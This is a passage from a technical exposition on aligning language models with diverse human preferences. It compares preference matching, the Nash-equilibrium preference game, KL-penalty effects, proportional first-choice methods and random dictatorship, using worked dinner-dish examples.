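In this case a penalty brings the answers closer to people's first choices. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.25, the original rankings lead to 40% curry, 36% lasagne and 24% stew. But much of the improvement comes from the choice of a uniform μ, which pulls the answers toward equal thirds, and the first choices aren't far from equal thirds.

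### Preference matching

A *preference-matching* policy gives each response a target probability derived from people's preferences. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores r(y), Shi and colleagues use the target

π\*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')), summed over all responses y'.

With two responses, this target matches the split in people's preferences exactly, whether 60 to 40 or 80 to 20. If people's rankings follow the Luce model, the probability it gives each response also equals the share of people who rank that response first. For preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, such as cyclic ones, Shi and colleagues regard the right target as an open question.

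The ordinary preference game can't reach this target, because Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have a majority winner. Shi and colleagues therefore asked whether different payoffs could. They proved that no payoffs make π\* the only solution for every possible target if

- the payoff is a constant C whenever both players give the same response;
- the payoff for giving y against a different response y' is f(π\*(y)/π\*(y')), where f is a smooth function;
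- neither C nor f depends on the target or on n, the number of possible responses.

The second condition reflects what comparisons reveal, since a Bradley–Terry preference depends only on the ratio of the two target probabilities.

The proof starts from the fact that, if π\* is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every opposing response. This has to remain true when a little of the target probability moves from one response to another, which forces f to have the form f(x) = c₁/x + c₂. The payoff of π\* against a response y is then

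c₂ + (C + (n − 1)c₁ − c₂) π\*(y).

For this to be the same for every y, c₂ must equal C + (n − 1)c₁. Since none of the constants may depend on n, c₁ must be zero. But then every payoff equals C, and every policy is a solution.

Preference matching becomes possible if the payoffs may depend on n, the number of possible responses. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the payoff is n − 1 when the responses are the same and −π\*(y')/π\*(y) when they differ. For the 60 to 40 split, a player gets 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, −2/3 for giving A against B, and −3/2 for giving B against A. Giving A 60% of the time has an expected payoff of zero against either response, and any other policy has a negative expected payoff against one of them. The opponent's equilibrium policy gives A only 40% of the time, so the two players no longer have the same equilibrium policy. This could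 work for a multiple-choice question with four options, but n is 10^1000 for 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The theorem covers games without a KL penalty, and Shi and colleagues leave penalized games for later work. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the fixed-point formula gives an answer. Let the payoff be log(P(y ≻ y')/P(y' ≻ y)), which equals r(y) − r(y'). Against any opponent, two responses' payoffs then differ by exactly the difference in their scores, so the regularized equilibrium is

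π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ).

With τ = 1 and a uniform reference model μ, this is π\*, and the same τ works for every split. With any other μ, each target probability is multiplied by the reference model's probability. Standard RLHF produces exactly the same result at the same penalty strength, so the game adds nothing for this purpose.

Developers normally use much weaker penalties. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual RLHF penalty strength between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, with a uniform μ, the model turns an 80 to 20 split in preferences into odds of about a million to one. They blame the KL penalty for this loss of variety, which is misleading, because without any penalty the model would never give the minority's response. More usefully, they point out that one coefficient controls both the entropy bonus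 and the pull towards μ.

The method gives the entropy bonus and the pull toward μ separate coefficients. With an entropy coefficient of 1 and a much weaker pull of 0.1, a 60 to 40 split in favor of A leads the policy to give A 65% of the time, even if μ gives A 90% of the time. In the experiments, the best results came from a setting between this one and the standard one, because quality fell as the entropy bonus grew. Noisy data may explain the drop. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training set, and if much of that disagreement was random error, a proportional policy would reproduce the errors.

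### Aiming at proportions directly

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to give each response as often as people rank it first. The method uses pairwise comparisons, which don't fully determine first choices. Suppose half of people rank the dishes curry, lasagne, stew and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair ties, and lasagne is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them lasagne, curry, stew and the reverse, every pair still ties, but curry is nobody's favourite. Any method that uses only the pairwise win rates, including the preference game, must treat these two populations alike.

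The comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other response. Kim and colleagues call this limit u(y) and make each response's probability proportional to it:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y'), summed over all responses y'.

For two responses, this matches any split exactly. In the cycle above, the limits are 45% for curry, 35% for lasagne and 20% for stew. They add up to 100%, so the policy matches the first choices exactly, whereas the unregularized equilibrium gave 60%, 10% and 30%.

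When the limits add up to more than one, the match is only approximate. In the earlier version of the dinner question, where each dish was the favourite of a third of people but lasagne beat both others, the limits are 2/3 for lasagne and 1/3 for each of the other dishes. The method gives lasagne half the time and the others a quarter of the time each. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of responses.

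The method also doesn't always choose the majority winner, because no rule can both do that and guarantee some probability to every response that someone ranks first. In Kim and colleagues' test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the Nash equilibrium's choice to a random film 77% of the time, and the proportional method's choice 60% of the time. Under the proportional method, every film got at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while the equilibrium left out some people's favourites entirely.

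Results with a language model were weaker. Kim and colleagues used the proportional method to train Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions about favourite colours, and the worst-treated colour got only 9% of its proportional share. Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, did worse, giving its worst-treated colour almost nothing. On a more realistic set of prompts, the proportional method's advantage was small for answers aimed at different levels of expertise and larger for answers that differed in style.

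Paraphrases are a further problem when the proportional method is applied to language models. Suppose the cycle contains twenty wordings of "curry" that tie with one another. Each wording has a limit of 0.45, so together they get 94% of the probability, although only 45% of people favour curry. Someone would have to merge the wordings first to prevent this. The preference game doesn't have this problem, because exact copies leave its equilibrium unchanged.

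Other approaches represent groups separately. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a set of reward models whose combined choices match the recorded win rates. A system could then pick one of these models at random for each answer. With a 60 to 40 split, models that favour A would carry 60% of the weight. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) discusses a method that simulates each community with its own language model and weights the models by population share. This method doesn't need to infer group sizes from comparisons, but it assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

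### The case for the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues defend the equilibrium's mixture by comparing it with the single response that a reward model would choose. In the cycle above, that response is lasagne, which wins the most comparisons overall, and the mixture is closer to people's first choices. Matching those choices would mean changing 25% of the equilibrium's answers, against 65% for a model that always says "lasagne". Liu and colleagues argue that always giving one response can suppress minority views, especially when a prompt asks for an opinion, so they count any mixture as a gain. However, an opinion question with two sides is just as contested, and the unregularized equilibrium for it is as one-sided as a reward model's choice. Liu and colleagues' Luce-model theorem doesn't cover this case, since it concerns long lists of responses.

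Maura-Rivero and colleagues also defend majority rule, arguing that a majority winner is a reasonable consensus and that the model should give the response most people rank first. If the people asking are a random sample of the population and 60% prefer A, always answering A gives people the answer they prefer 60% of the time. A 60 to 40 mixture does so only 52% of the time, because it often gives people the answer the other group wanted. And if the question has a correct answer that 40% of people get wrong, a model that answers in proportion to people's preferences would be wrong 40% of the time.

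Exact proportionality can also exclude a good compromise. Voting theorists call the exactly proportional rule *random dictatorship*, because it picks a person at random and gives their favourite. Suppose a hundred equal groups each have a different favourite dish but all rank lasagne a close second. Under random dictatorship, each group would get its favourite 1% of the time, and nobody would ever get lasagne. The equilibrium is instead to give lasagne every time, because it beats every other dish by 99 to 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, but that there is no limit to how far its total benefit can fall below the best possible.

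The equilibrium, by contrast, has a guarantee about average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem for the case where each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Among all rules that use only anonymous comparisons, the unregularized equilibrium has nearly the smallest worst-case loss in average satisfaction when people's choices closely track how much they like each response. The guarantee also holds with the KL penalty if the equilibrium is compared only with policies no further from μ. But it covers only the average over everyone, so a policy can satisfy it and still never give a minority the answer it prefers.
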